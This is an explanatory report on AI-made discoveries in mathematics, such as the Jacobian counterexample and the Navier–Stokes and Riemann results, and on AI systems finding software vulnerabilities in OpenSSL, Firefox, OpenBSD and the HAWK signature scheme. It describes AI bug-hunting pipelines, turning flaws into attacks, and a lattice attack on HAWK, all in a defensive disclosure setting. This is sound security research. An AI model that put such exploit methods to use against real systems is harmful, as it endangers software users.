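Noga Alon of Princeton called the solution an outstanding achievement, and said it would be fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Arul Shankar, a number theorist, took the proof as evidence that AI models can have original ideas and carry them out. According to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem that stumped humans* (2026), Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto wrote that it was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. OpenAI chose the mathematicians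 who saw the result early, and it published their reactions, so these are not a random sample of opinion. Bloom was more reserved. He gave "a moderated yes" to the question of whether mathematicians now understand discrete geometry better, because number theory turned out to have more to offer there than anyone had suspected.

Other researchers soon took up the idea. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists five later papers. One, by Bloom, Sawin and two others, argues that the sum-product conjecture is false for real numbers. The conjecture says that if you take all the sums and all the products of pairs of numbers from a set of size n, at least one of the two collections must have nearly n² distinct members. Another paper shows that finding the two points in a set that are furthest apart, a basic geometric task, is slow in high dimensions if a standard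 hypothesis about algorithms is true. In October OpenAI released a claimed disproof of a weaker form of that hypothesis. If the disproof is correct, the hypothesis that the paper assumes is also false.

The unit-distance disproof is a strong discovery under both parts of the working definition, because specialists had tried and failed to settle the question and others have since built on the answer. It is also the clearest case here of a model finding the whole argument by itself, although people chose the problem and checked the proof.

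### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map takes a list of numbers and returns a list of the same length, using only addition and multiplication. Its Jacobian at a point is the factor by which it stretches or shrinks small volumes there. If the Jacobian at a point is not zero, inputs close to that point all have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture is that if the Jacobian is the same non-zero number everywhere, then no two inputs share an output, however far apart they are, and a second polynomial map can undo the first. The one-variable case is easy, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line.

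According to Chavez Calva, in *Counterexample Machines*, Ott-Heinrich Keller formulated the conjecture in 1939. METR's note *How much has discovery accelerated?* lists it among the eighteen problems that the mathematician Stephen Smale set for the next century in 1998. On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. He works at Anthropic and Harvard University, and Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that he used the company's Claude Fable 5 model. Terence Tao writes out the map in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new. With x, y and z as the inputs, the three outputs are:

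1. (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
2. y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
3. 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The Jacobian of this map is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that different inputs have different outputs. But the inputs (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second input, 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy both equal −1/2. The first coordinate of the output is then −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, the second is −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0, and the third is 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0.

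This check needs only school arithmetic, and software can compute the Jacobian almost instantly. A single counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, whereas a proof would have had to cover every possible map. Chavez Calva reports that others confirmed the algebra within hours using ordinary mathematical software. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, verified the map in Isabelle, a proof checker separate from Lean. The unit-distance disproof is also a counterexample, but it is harder to check. It refutes a claim about growth, so it consists of an infinite family of arrangements and needs a long proof.

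Finding the map was much harder than checking it. Tao counted 1,299 coefficients that must be zero for the Jacobian to be constant, while each of the three formulas has at most 120 coefficients to adjust. He thinks a brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the map.

Mathematicians have since worked out why the map exists. In Tao's version, it multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any one of them can be the linear polynomial while the other two form the quadratic, so each typical output comes from three different inputs. Tao still has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for one step of the construction.

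The counterexample disproves the conjecture for three or more variables, but the two-variable case remains open. It is a strong discovery because the problem had been well known for so long. It is less clear how much credit Claude should get. According to Ramos and colleagues, Alpöge's announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude with work leading to the map, which leaves open how much direction Alpöge gave.

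### OpenAI's ten results and the non-sofic group

On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of Astra, its next major model. Each settles or makes substantial progress on a question that had been open for at least ten years.

| Subject | Result |
|---|---|
| Sphere packing | New upper limits on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space |
| Error-correcting codes | Exponentially better bounds on how large a code can be when its codewords must differ by a given amount |
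| Groups | Existence of a non-sofic group |
| Operator algebras | Disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture |
| Arithmetic circuits | New lower limits on the work needed to compute the permanent, a quantity similar to a determinant |
| Quantum games | An exponential limit on the chance of winning many copies of a two-player game at once |
| Lattices | Proof that even a rough answer to the closest vector problem, which is related to cryptography, is hard to compute |
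| Convex geometry | Ehrhart's volume conjecture, in every dimension |
| Colouring networks | A much higher lower limit in a Ramsey problem (Erdős problem 183) |
| Extremal graph theory | Answers to Erdős problems 146 and 180 |

The non-sofic group attracted the most attention. A group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can imitate it as closely as one likes. The whole numbers under addition are sofic because the turns of a large enough clock imitate addition over any limited range. On a clock with a million hours, for example, turning by 3 and then by 5 is the same as turning by 8. For other groups, the imitation may contain errors, as long as the share of objects affected can be made as small as one likes. Mathematicians did not know whether every group is sofic, and Astra constructed one that is not. According to METR's note, this is half of Problem 100 on a list of open problems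 kept by the mathematician Ben Green. The other half, a similar question about matrices instead of shuffles, remains open.

OpenAI says that its system produced all the mathematical arguments. Employees used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalised each argument in Lean. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes a 249-page collection whose Lean files contain no "sorry", which Lean users write in place of a missing step, so anyone can rerun the logical check. Scientific American (2026) quotes a complaint that OpenAI's work should meet the same academic standards as other research, and the company's reply that it planned small updates to a paper.

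If its formal statement matches the original question, the non-sofic group is a strong discovery, because it answers a central question in group theory. The other nine results probably vary in strength, since some of the problems, like many Erdős problems, may have stayed open for lack of attention.

### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. For a fluid that cannot be compressed, the main equation is

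∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure, ν measures viscosity (how thick the fluid is) and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side is the acceleration of the fluid. In 1934 Jean Leray proved that solutions exist in a generalised sense, but nobody could show whether a flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth. The alternative is a singularity, where the speed grows without limit within a finite time. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Its official statement has four versions, and settling any of them is enough. A and B state that smooth flows last forever, while C and D state that they can break down and allow an outside force.

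OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, published on 8 September 2026, claims to prove statements C and D of the problem. In the solution, a smooth force sets a fluid at rest in motion, and a vortex spirals inward and stretches into a thin strand. The vortex speeds up without limit, but its energy stays finite.

The problem is still hard with an outside force, because that force must stay smooth. One can choose any motion that breaks down and use the equation to calculate the force that would produce it, but that force usually becomes infinite too. For the force to stay smooth, the other terms in the equation must cancel precisely even as they become enormous.

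Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had already come close to solving the prize problem. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, they had developed a way to build a singularity from an infinite sequence of layers, each of which is a smooth solution. Their result fell short because the layers' combined force was not smooth. Charles Fefferman of Princeton, who wrote the official statement of the problem, called the two mathematicians the heroes of the story.

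OpenAI began its attempt on 1 September after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems. Its staff assigned different groups of AI agents to different versions of each problem. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related question about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. The staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents there from the other problems. They also used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on to others, including the successful group of around 10,000 agents. The agents had a proof about 88 hours after the start, and formalising it in Lean took another 17 hours. An OpenAI mathematician put the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine.

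The rumours concerned Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had used several AI models to solve a version of the Euler problem with an outside force. Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had benefited from their work. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw any of it before publication, but Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes solution follows a method similar to Alpöge and Buckmaster's.

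The Lean file is the main reason to believe the result, but it is weaker evidence for the argument in the written paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study of 6 October in which Anders Hansen's team at Cambridge found that the formal proof does not match that argument. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, the formal check gives little assurance about the proof in the paper.

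The Clay Institute announced on 11 September that the problem had "apparently been settled" and that its review would be slow. Under its rules, a solution must be in print for two years and win general acceptance before the institute considers a prize. OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge posted a 79-page paper in which they claim that a singularity forms with no outside force, which would be a stronger result. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, they had not yet released a file of numerical data needed to check a key step, so nobody outside the team could fully verify the claim.

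OpenAI's result is a strong discovery if the Lean statement correctly expresses the problem, because specialists had worked on it for decades. The result was less autonomous than the unit-distance disproof, because the strategy has a clear human precedent and people decided which problems to pursue and which ideas to share between the agents. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) calls the result a milestone and stresses that it came from mathematicians and AI models working together.

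### The zeros of the Riemann zeta function

Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger. A formula estimates how many there are below any number x, and the true count is sometimes above the estimate and sometimes below it. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann showed that the size of these deviations depends on where the zeta function equals zero. The zeros that matter are complex numbers with real parts between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis is that their real parts are all exactly 1/2.

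Mathematicians can make progress towards the hypothesis by ruling out zeros in part of this strip. If no zero has a real part above some number s, the count of primes below x differs from the estimate by at most roughly x^s. Before October 2026, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a thin region at the edge, which gets narrower further up the strip.

On 6 October OpenAI released a 199-page proof, written by an internal model, that no zero has a real part above 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) explain in *On mass-produced math* that, by symmetry, this rules out a quarter of the strip, one eighth on each side. There are about 5 × 10^77 primes below 10^80. Ignoring smaller factors, the new result limits the error in estimating this count to about 10^70, while the Riemann hypothesis would limit it to about 10^40. The proof also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a related family that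 describes how primes are spread among sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13 and so on.

OpenAI says this result did not come from the standard procedure it used for the others it released that day. The proof came with a Lean file. The formal statement in that file is only nine lines long and uses Mathlib's existing definition of the zeta function. At least one outside programmer repeated the check. Leech and colleagues report a mixed view of the proof's originality. It contains a new sieve (a technique for counting primes), but its stated contribution is making two existing methods compatible. Frank Calegari, a number theorist at the University of Chicago, wrote that nobody had imagined proving such a strong partial result without proving the Riemann hypothesis too.

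Six weeks later, on 20 November, Alpöge released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, in about 17 million lines of Lean that he had produced with Claude. If every relevant zero has a real part of 1/2, then none has a real part above 7/8, so a correct proof of the hypothesis would also establish OpenAI's claim. The claim would then be true even if the 199-page argument for it is unsound.

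The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified Alpöge's proof in a Lean community blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the final theorem is exactly Mathlib's statement of the Riemann hypothesis, which experts had examined before. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have themselves been formally proved never to accept a false proof. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT also published a record of his checks, and that the verified proof includes the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions. The proof therefore covers everything in OpenAI's claim.

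No one has yet read the whole argument. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach, that Claude then "far outpaced" him, and that he is not yet an expert in the parts it worked out. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof is correct, but said that mathematicians had wanted to know why the hypothesis was true. Brian Conrad of Stanford called it outrageous to release a proof that its author did not fully understand. Calegari defended Alpöge, arguing that he had found the proof but had not claimed to have written it in the usual sense. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has published a draft explanation of the methods.

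As of 22 November the Clay Institute still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved, in keeping with its two-year rule. Both results are strong discoveries by the working definition, because generations of specialists had failed to prove either. OpenAI's result may not be useful for long. Leech and colleagues point to a follow-up paper that uses it, but any application that needs only the statement of the result, and not its proof, can now rely on the full hypothesis. The lasting value of OpenAI's result depends on whether the new sieve helps with other problems.

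### What single cases cannot show

A list of successes does not show how often a system fails. When OpenAI published its ten results, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, pointed out that the company had not stated how many other problems it had tried without success. A laboratory that solved ten of 12 problems could publish the same announcement as one that solved ten of 1,000, though the first system's success rate would be about 83% and the second's 1%.

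OpenAI put the cost of the tokens needed to find all ten solutions at about $2,000, though Willison read this as the cost of each solution. Either way, the figure leaves out any problems the model failed to solve. If the model also failed on 90 similar problems at the same cost per attempt, the cost per solution would be ten times as high.

OpenAI's Navier–Stokes announcement also leaves out how far the agents got on the other problems the company tried, which were the remaining open Millennium problems and a few others. OpenAI disclosed more in October, when its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gave statistics on the problems attempted along with a large batch of results.

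Famous cases can also give the misleading impression that AI systems are mainly good at finding counterexamples. The unit-distance disproof, the Jacobian map, the non-sofic group and the Navier–Stokes singularity all show that something exists which many people had doubted or been unable to find. But Leech and colleagues classify only 21% of the problems in the October batch as solved by a counterexample. Perhaps counterexamples to famous conjectures attract more attention than other results.

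Laboratories also hold results back. On 26 October OpenAI announced that a model had proved the first part of another Millennium problem, on the mathematical foundations of the Yang–Mills theory used in particle physics. According to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*, five outside physicists said on 10 November that they were satisfied after comparing the Lean statement with the problem. They published the Lean code, but the 1,147-page written proof remained private, and nobody had explained why. METR warns in a note that companies may be making other discoveries that they do not disclose at all, particularly about how to build AI more efficiently. Because unreported failures make AI systems look more capable than they are and undisclosed successes make them look less capable, readers cannot tell from the published cases whether an estimate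 based on them would be too high or too low.

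## Software vulnerabilities found by AI in real programs

AI systems have reported far more software flaws than new theorems. When a program's maintainers confirm a flaw, they rate its severity and publish a fix that credits the finder. The flaw usually also gets a CVE number, which identifies it in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Nearly all accounts of this work come from companies that sell AI models or security services, and these companies choose which successes to announce. Readers can check some of the companies' claims against the maintainers' records.

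### How the search works

An AI search for flaws resembles a careful human review. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, describe the procedure they use at Anthropic:

1. The researchers put the program and its source code in an isolated environment with no internet connection.
2. A model rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain a flaw. A file that only lists constants gets a 1, and one that reads raw data from the internet gets a 5.
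3. Many copies of the model start work on the highest-rated files. Each copy gets a different file, so that they do not all find the same flaw. The instruction is little more than a request to find a vulnerability.
4. Each copy reads the code, picks out something that looks wrong, and runs the program to see whether it really is.
5. The copy reports that it found nothing, or describes the flaw and supplies an input that triggers it.
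6. Another copy reads the report and judges whether the flaw is real and serious enough to matter.
7. Human specialists check the most serious reports before the company sends them to the maintainers.

Suppose an image viewer reserves memory for 256 colours, and every image file includes a count of its colours. A model reading the code finds no check that this count is at most 256. This may not be a flaw, because another part of the viewer may reject such files first. To test it, the model makes a file with the colour count set to 300 and opens it in the viewer. If the viewer writes past the end of the reserved memory, the flaw is real. If it shows an error message, the model looks for flaws elsewhere.

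To check for memory errors like this one, Carlini and colleagues use AddressSanitizer, which stops a program as soon as it accesses memory it should not. It serves the same purpose as the evaluator in AlphaEvolve, but gives only a yes or a no. It cannot detect a flaw that causes no memory error, such as a shop's website showing one customer another customer's invoices. The team looked mainly for memory errors, partly because they are easy to confirm, so its results are weaker evidence about other kinds of flaw.

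Fuzzing, an older automatic method, feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs and records which ones make it crash. It does not need to analyse what the code is for, and every crash comes with an input that reproduces it. But it is unlikely to find a flaw that appears only under rare conditions. If an error occurs only when a 32-bit number in a file has one particular value out of about 4.3 billion, a million random guesses have about a 0.02% chance of triggering it. A model that reads the code can work out the value and write a file that contains it.

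Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found a flaw in FFmpeg, a library that nearly every major video service relies on. The flaw had been exploitable for 16 years, even though researchers have fuzzed FFmpeg heavily and written whole papers on how to do it. The program uses a reserved number to mark unused entries in a table, and a separate counter can reach the same number. Ordinary videos never bring the counter close to that number, so a fuzzer is unlikely to either, but anyone who reads the right lines together can see that nothing limits the counter. Carlini and colleagues did not rate the flaw as critical, because they thought it would be hard to use in an attack.

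### Google's Big Sleep

Google DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, built Big Sleep, one of the first agents of this kind. Google's *A summer of security* reports that Big Sleep had found its first real-world vulnerability by November 2024. The flaw was a memory error in SQLite, a widely used open-source database program. TechRadar's *One of Google's "big AI" projects uncovered some serious security threats* reports that people had already fuzzed SQLite several times, that Big Sleep found the flaw before it reached a public release, and that SQLite's developers fixed it the same day.

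Google called Big Sleep's discovery the first public example of an AI agent finding a previously unknown, exploitable memory error in widely used software. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* explains that Google acknowledged other AI tools had already found different types of flaw, so the claim is narrower than some headlines suggested.

The next SQLite case, in 2025, was unusual because attackers already knew about the flaw. Google Cloud says the company's threat-intelligence group, which tracks attackers, worked with Big Sleep to identify it just before the attackers were going to use it. Google believes this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attack in this way. SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability* reports that the company refused to share any details. Outsiders therefore cannot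 tell whether Big Sleep searched the whole program or the intelligence had already narrowed the search to a few lines. Finding the flaw was a discovery because it was not publicly known, but a weak one because someone else had found it first.

### AISLE and OpenSSL

The startup AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, began searching OpenSSL in August 2025. OpenSSL is an open-source library that encrypts much of the world's internet traffic, and security researchers have examined it for decades. Fort (2025) announced the first finds in *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*, and two larger batches followed.

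| OpenSSL release | Flaws found by AISLE | Severity, as rated by OpenSSL |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3 of 4 | Two of the three were Moderate |
| January 2026 | 12 of 12 | One High, one Moderate, ten Low |
| April 2026 | 5 of 7 | All Low |

The High-severity flaw could have let an attacker run code on another computer under specific conditions. Three of the January flaws dated back to 1998–2000. Fort reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that AISLE's system also wrote the fixes OpenSSL adopted for ten of the 20 flaws, either unchanged or with small changes. AISLE says it caught six more problems before the faulty code reached any release.

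OpenSSL's maintainers largely agree with this account. Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, confirmed that AISLE had disclosed all 12 of the January flaws and praised the quality of its reports. AISLE was not always the only finder, though. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* also credits a researcher at another company, Metadust, for the Moderate flaw from January. Fort lists other finders for three of the five April flaws, including teams at Tencent and Seoul National University.

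OpenSSL rated one of those three flaws Low because an attacker could use it only under narrow conditions, while the US government's National Vulnerability Database scored it 9.1 out of 10, or Critical. Any count of critical flaws found by AI therefore depends on whose ratings are used.

*AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, AISLE's own account, reports that people still choose the targets and oversee and improve the system, but do not look for the flaws. For prominent targets, they also review the fixes and reports before sending them, though the company says this review rarely changes anything.

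In the summer of 2026, AISLE announced eight CVEs in the databases MySQL, MariaDB and PostgreSQL, and 21 security issues in FFmpeg. On 2 September it announced six CVEs in curl, a data transfer tool built into many devices. It said that systems from OpenAI and Anthropic had found none there. The curl maintainers fixed all six.

METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* gives a rough idea of the share of vulnerabilities that such systems find. Of the flaws disclosed in 2026 up to the summer, 15 of 36 in curl and 37 of 342 in Firefox carried some sign that AI had found them. For OpenSSL, METR could corroborate 18 of 39 as AI discoveries. Another nine came from people linked to AI companies, but METR could not verify how they were found. These figures could be too low, because researchers do not have to disclose AI use. The curl figure could also be too high, because 14 of the 15 signs show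 only that the finder worked for an AI security company.

### Claude and Firefox

In late 2025, Anthropic's researchers wanted a harder test for their models and chose the Firefox browser because so many people had already searched it for flaws. In *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first asked Claude Opus 4.6 to find published flaws in old versions of the browser. It found a high percentage of them, but the researchers could not rule out that it remembered some from its training. They then had it search the current version for unreported flaws, which could not have been in its training data.

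Claude reported its first flaw after 20 minutes. One Anthropic researcher reproduced it on a separate machine, two colleagues confirmed it, and the team sent it to Mozilla, the organisation behind Firefox, with a fix that Claude had drafted. By then Claude had produced 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla's staff told the team to send everything in bulk without checking each case, so Mozilla took over part of the sorting from Anthropic.

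Over two weeks in January 2026, the team covered nearly 6,000 files and submitted 112 reports. Carlini and colleagues say that all 112 were real bugs, and Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed more than 100. Only 22 of the 112 were vulnerabilities. The Hacker News (2026) reports that 14 of these were high severity, seven moderate and one low. Those 14 equal almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws that Mozilla fixed in all of 2025.

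A tool can confirm automatically that a program misuses memory, but someone who knows the program has to decide whether an attacker could exploit the error. Mozilla's staff made that judgement in this search, which reduced the count by four-fifths.

Ben Asher and colleagues estimate that finding a flaw costs about a tenth as much as turning it into an attack. They report spending $4,000 on several hundred attempts to turn flaws into attacks. Only two succeeded, in a test environment without some of the browser's usual protections.

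### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it considered too capable at cybersecurity to release widely. It gave a group of companies and open-source developers access through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could fix important software before others had similar models. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. On 21 August it made the successor model available in its own security product and set up a $35 million fund for open-source software (Anthropic, *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, 2026).

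The best-documented find is a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD numbers the data it sends over a network, and the numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The code compared two of these numbers in a way that works only if they are close together, but it didn't check that one of them was in range. As a result, two conditions that should never be true together could both be true, and the system would crash. Finding the flaw required noticing the missing check, which was harmless by itself, and seeing how it interacted with the wraparound several lines later. OpenBSD's developers have since fixed the flaw.

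The search that found this vulnerability took about 1,000 runs and cost less than $20,000. It also produced several dozen other findings, so the average computing cost was a few hundred dollars per finding. The successful run cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that this figure means little, because nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed. A search of FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000. These costs don't include the time people spent building the system and checking its reports.

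Carlini and colleagues say the model found almost all the flaws without human help after the first instruction. However, people chose which programs to search, and outside contractors checked reports before maintainers received them.

Carlini and colleagues also claim that Mythos Preview found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. This is much harder to check, because as of April maintainers had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities the team had found, and the team does not describe a flaw publicly until it is fixed or a deadline of up to 135 days has passed. As a partial safeguard, the team published a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a document, for some of its unreleased reports. Once Anthropic releases one of these reports, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company already had the report in April.

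The claim of thousands is based on a sample of 198 reports. Contractors who reviewed them gave the same severity rating as the model for 89% and a rating within one level of it for 98%. If the remaining reports are similar, most of the claimed flaws are real and serious. But the team sends contractors the most severe findings first, so the 198 may not be typical. The contractors also worked for Anthropic, while the maintainers of each program make the final decision on severity. The Firefox reports all described real bugs, but most of those bugs did not count as vulnerabilities.

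### Can smaller models find the same flaws?

Soon after the announcement, AISLE's founder, Fort, questioned how much these results depended on having such a powerful model. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort took flaws that Anthropic had publicised and gave smaller, cheaper models only the relevant code. All eight models tested found a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system. One of them uses only 3.6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time and costs $0.11 per million tokens. The OpenBSD flaw was harder. One small model explained it fully and another partly, while a third labelled the code safe.

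Fort argues that the advantage in AI security lies less in the model than in the whole system, meaning the choice of targets, the testing, the sorting of reports and the trust of maintainers. He adds that no model was best at everything. The one that fully explained the OpenBSD flaw failed a simple exercise in which code looks dangerous but discards the user's input before using it. A smaller model passed, but few of the large commercial ones did. If cheap models are good enough, a company can run them over every file instead of choosing which files to check with an expensive one.

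Critics replied that Fort had removed the hardest part of the task. A commenter in *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, a forum discussion, compared Mythos Preview's task to finding a needle in a haystack and the small models' task to telling a needle from a single straw. Fort had also given the models background about the FreeBSD code, including that a certain length came from data sent over the network, which comes close to telling them what to suspect. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* objects that people cited the test as though a cheap model could find the same flaws in a large program unaided, which Fort had not claimed. He described his tests as narrow and beginning after a good system has isolated the code.

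False alarms were the larger problem. A reader, Chase Brower, noticed that one of the small models still reported a flaw when he showed it the repaired FreeBSD code. Fort then ran six models three times on each version of the code. They found the flaw in all 18 runs on the faulty code, but also reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs on the repaired code. Only one model gave the correct answer in every run.

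Suppose a model with that error rate checks a program with 20,000 functions, of which 20 contain a flaw. If it caught every flaw but wrongly flagged two-thirds of the sound functions, it would return 20 real flaws and 13,320 false alarms. The true number of false alarms would be lower, because most functions do not look like a recently repaired flaw. Still, no maintainer could use the output without a further step, such as running the program, to remove most of the false alarms. Fort draws the same conclusion and takes it as support for his view that the surrounding system matters most.

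AISLE then tried to answer the haystack objection with a simple scanner, described in *System Over Model*, that uses small models to search an entire codebase without hints about where to look. According to the company, the scanner repeatedly detected the FreeBSD flaw, even with the 3.6-billion-parameter model, and found new bugs in FreeBSD that the maintainers confirmed. In August, APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026) reported a similar result from an independent researcher, who used commercially available models in a workflow he designed to replicate finds credited to Mythos Preview.

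Replications of this kind are easier than finding unknown flaws, because the tester already knows that the program contains a flaw and can recognise the right answer among many wrong ones. The new FreeBSD bugs are better evidence because nobody knew about them beforehand. They show that small models can find real flaws in a full codebase, but not that small models can find as many flaws as larger models, or equally serious ones, for the same money.

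Direct comparisons in the field are not decisive either. AISLE reported one of the April OpenSSL flaws 63 days before Anthropic did, but it had been searching OpenSSL since the previous August. AISLE also credits itself and Anthropic with three FreeBSD flaws each in the spring of 2026. A fair test would give both systems the same unfamiliar program and budget, then count the flaws that maintainers accept and the false reports they have to read. Both companies also have a commercial interest in the comparison, since Anthropic sells models and AISLE sells the system around them.

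On the evidence so far, the critics are right that choosing where to look and rejecting false alarms are harder than recognising a flaw in a few lines of code. Fort is probably right that a well-designed system can do much of this with cheaper models. Anthropic's own procedure ranks files, runs the program and adds a second review, so Mythos Preview's results also depend partly on the system around it. Models seem to differ more in turning flaws into working attacks. When Anthropic repeated its Firefox attack test, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times, compared with twice for Opus 4.6, and Fort accepts that the most sophisticated of Mythos Preview's attacks went beyond what the small models proposed.

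### Weak and strong discoveries in software

Most of the flaws described so far are weak discoveries, because they are new instances of familiar errors, such as using memory after releasing it or following an invalid pointer. The High-severity OpenSSL flaw was important to fix, but it too belongs to one of the oldest known types.

Experts had examined OpenSSL and OpenBSD for over 20 years without finding these flaws, but they were looking for any flaw, and they found many others. No specialist had suspected these particular flaws, looked for them and given up. Several of the OpenSSL flaws had more than one finder within a few months, which suggests that a competent specialist could find them given time. The OpenBSD flaw comes closest to being an exception, because finding it took subtle reasoning and the code was unusually well reviewed.

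In curl, the flaws AI finds also tend to be less severe than others. According to METR's note, 12 of the 15 curl flaws with signs of AI discovery were rated Low, compared with 10 of the other 21. This may reflect the reporting practices of the companies that searched curl more than the abilities of their systems, since a company that reports everything it finds will report many minor flaws.

There are few, if any, clear cases of an AI system finding a new class of attack, and none of the flaws above qualifies. One case that may come close is the "HTTP/2 Bomb", which the security firm Calif found with OpenAI's Codex. HTTP/2 is a set of rules that browsers and websites use to exchange data. Radware's *When Machines Find What Humans Missed for Decades* describes the find as a chain of roughly ten-year-old techniques that human researchers had not connected. A combination of known techniques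 can still be a strong discovery if others adopt it, but Radware presents this case as evidence that AI can be dangerous without finding new types of flaw.

### Weaknesses in cryptographic methods

The strongest results in security concern the mathematics behind encryption. The OpenSSL flaws were mistakes in implementing a method, so programmers could fix them without changing the method. A weakness in the method itself affects every program that uses it, including those written correctly.

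Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports two such results from Mythos Preview. The more important is an attack on HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures, which let a computer confirm who sent a message. In 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for new signature schemes secure against quantum computers. HAWK had passed two rounds of expert review over two years and was in the third.

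HAWK relies on a problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Roughly, the public key describes a grid that someone has rotated, and an attacker who works out the rotation can forge signatures. Every grid has symmetries, which are movements that leave it looking the same, such as a quarter turn of a square grid. Van Gent and Pulles (2025) had proved that an attacker who knew a suitable symmetry of HAWK's lattice could reduce the problem to one of at most half the size, but this was a threat only if the attacker could find such a symmetry.

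Mythos Preview found one and a way to compute it. Straznickas and Weis (2026) show that recovering a key then comes down to repeatedly finding the shortest step between points in a lattice of n/2 + 1 dimensions, where n is the number in the scheme's name. HAWK-256, the smallest version, needs 129 dimensions. The work grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so halving the dimensions roughly halves the exponent. Anthropic estimates that breaking HAWK-256 now takes an expected 2^38 steps, down from 2^64, which is about 67 million times fewer.

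HAWK-256 is a deliberately weak version of HAWK that its designers offered as a challenge, and attacking the versions meant for real use is still impractical. Restoring their intended security would require doubling the key size, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal because its main advantage was efficiency. The attack on the challenge version takes a few hours, so others can run it to check the result. The Hacker News (2026) reports that HAWK's designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's process on 29 July, the day after Anthropic published it.

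The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in lattices, and mostly gave practical advice, such as how to keep track of ideas. Two copies of the model developed the key idea together, with the second finding a way to make it work after the first had rejected it as infeasible.

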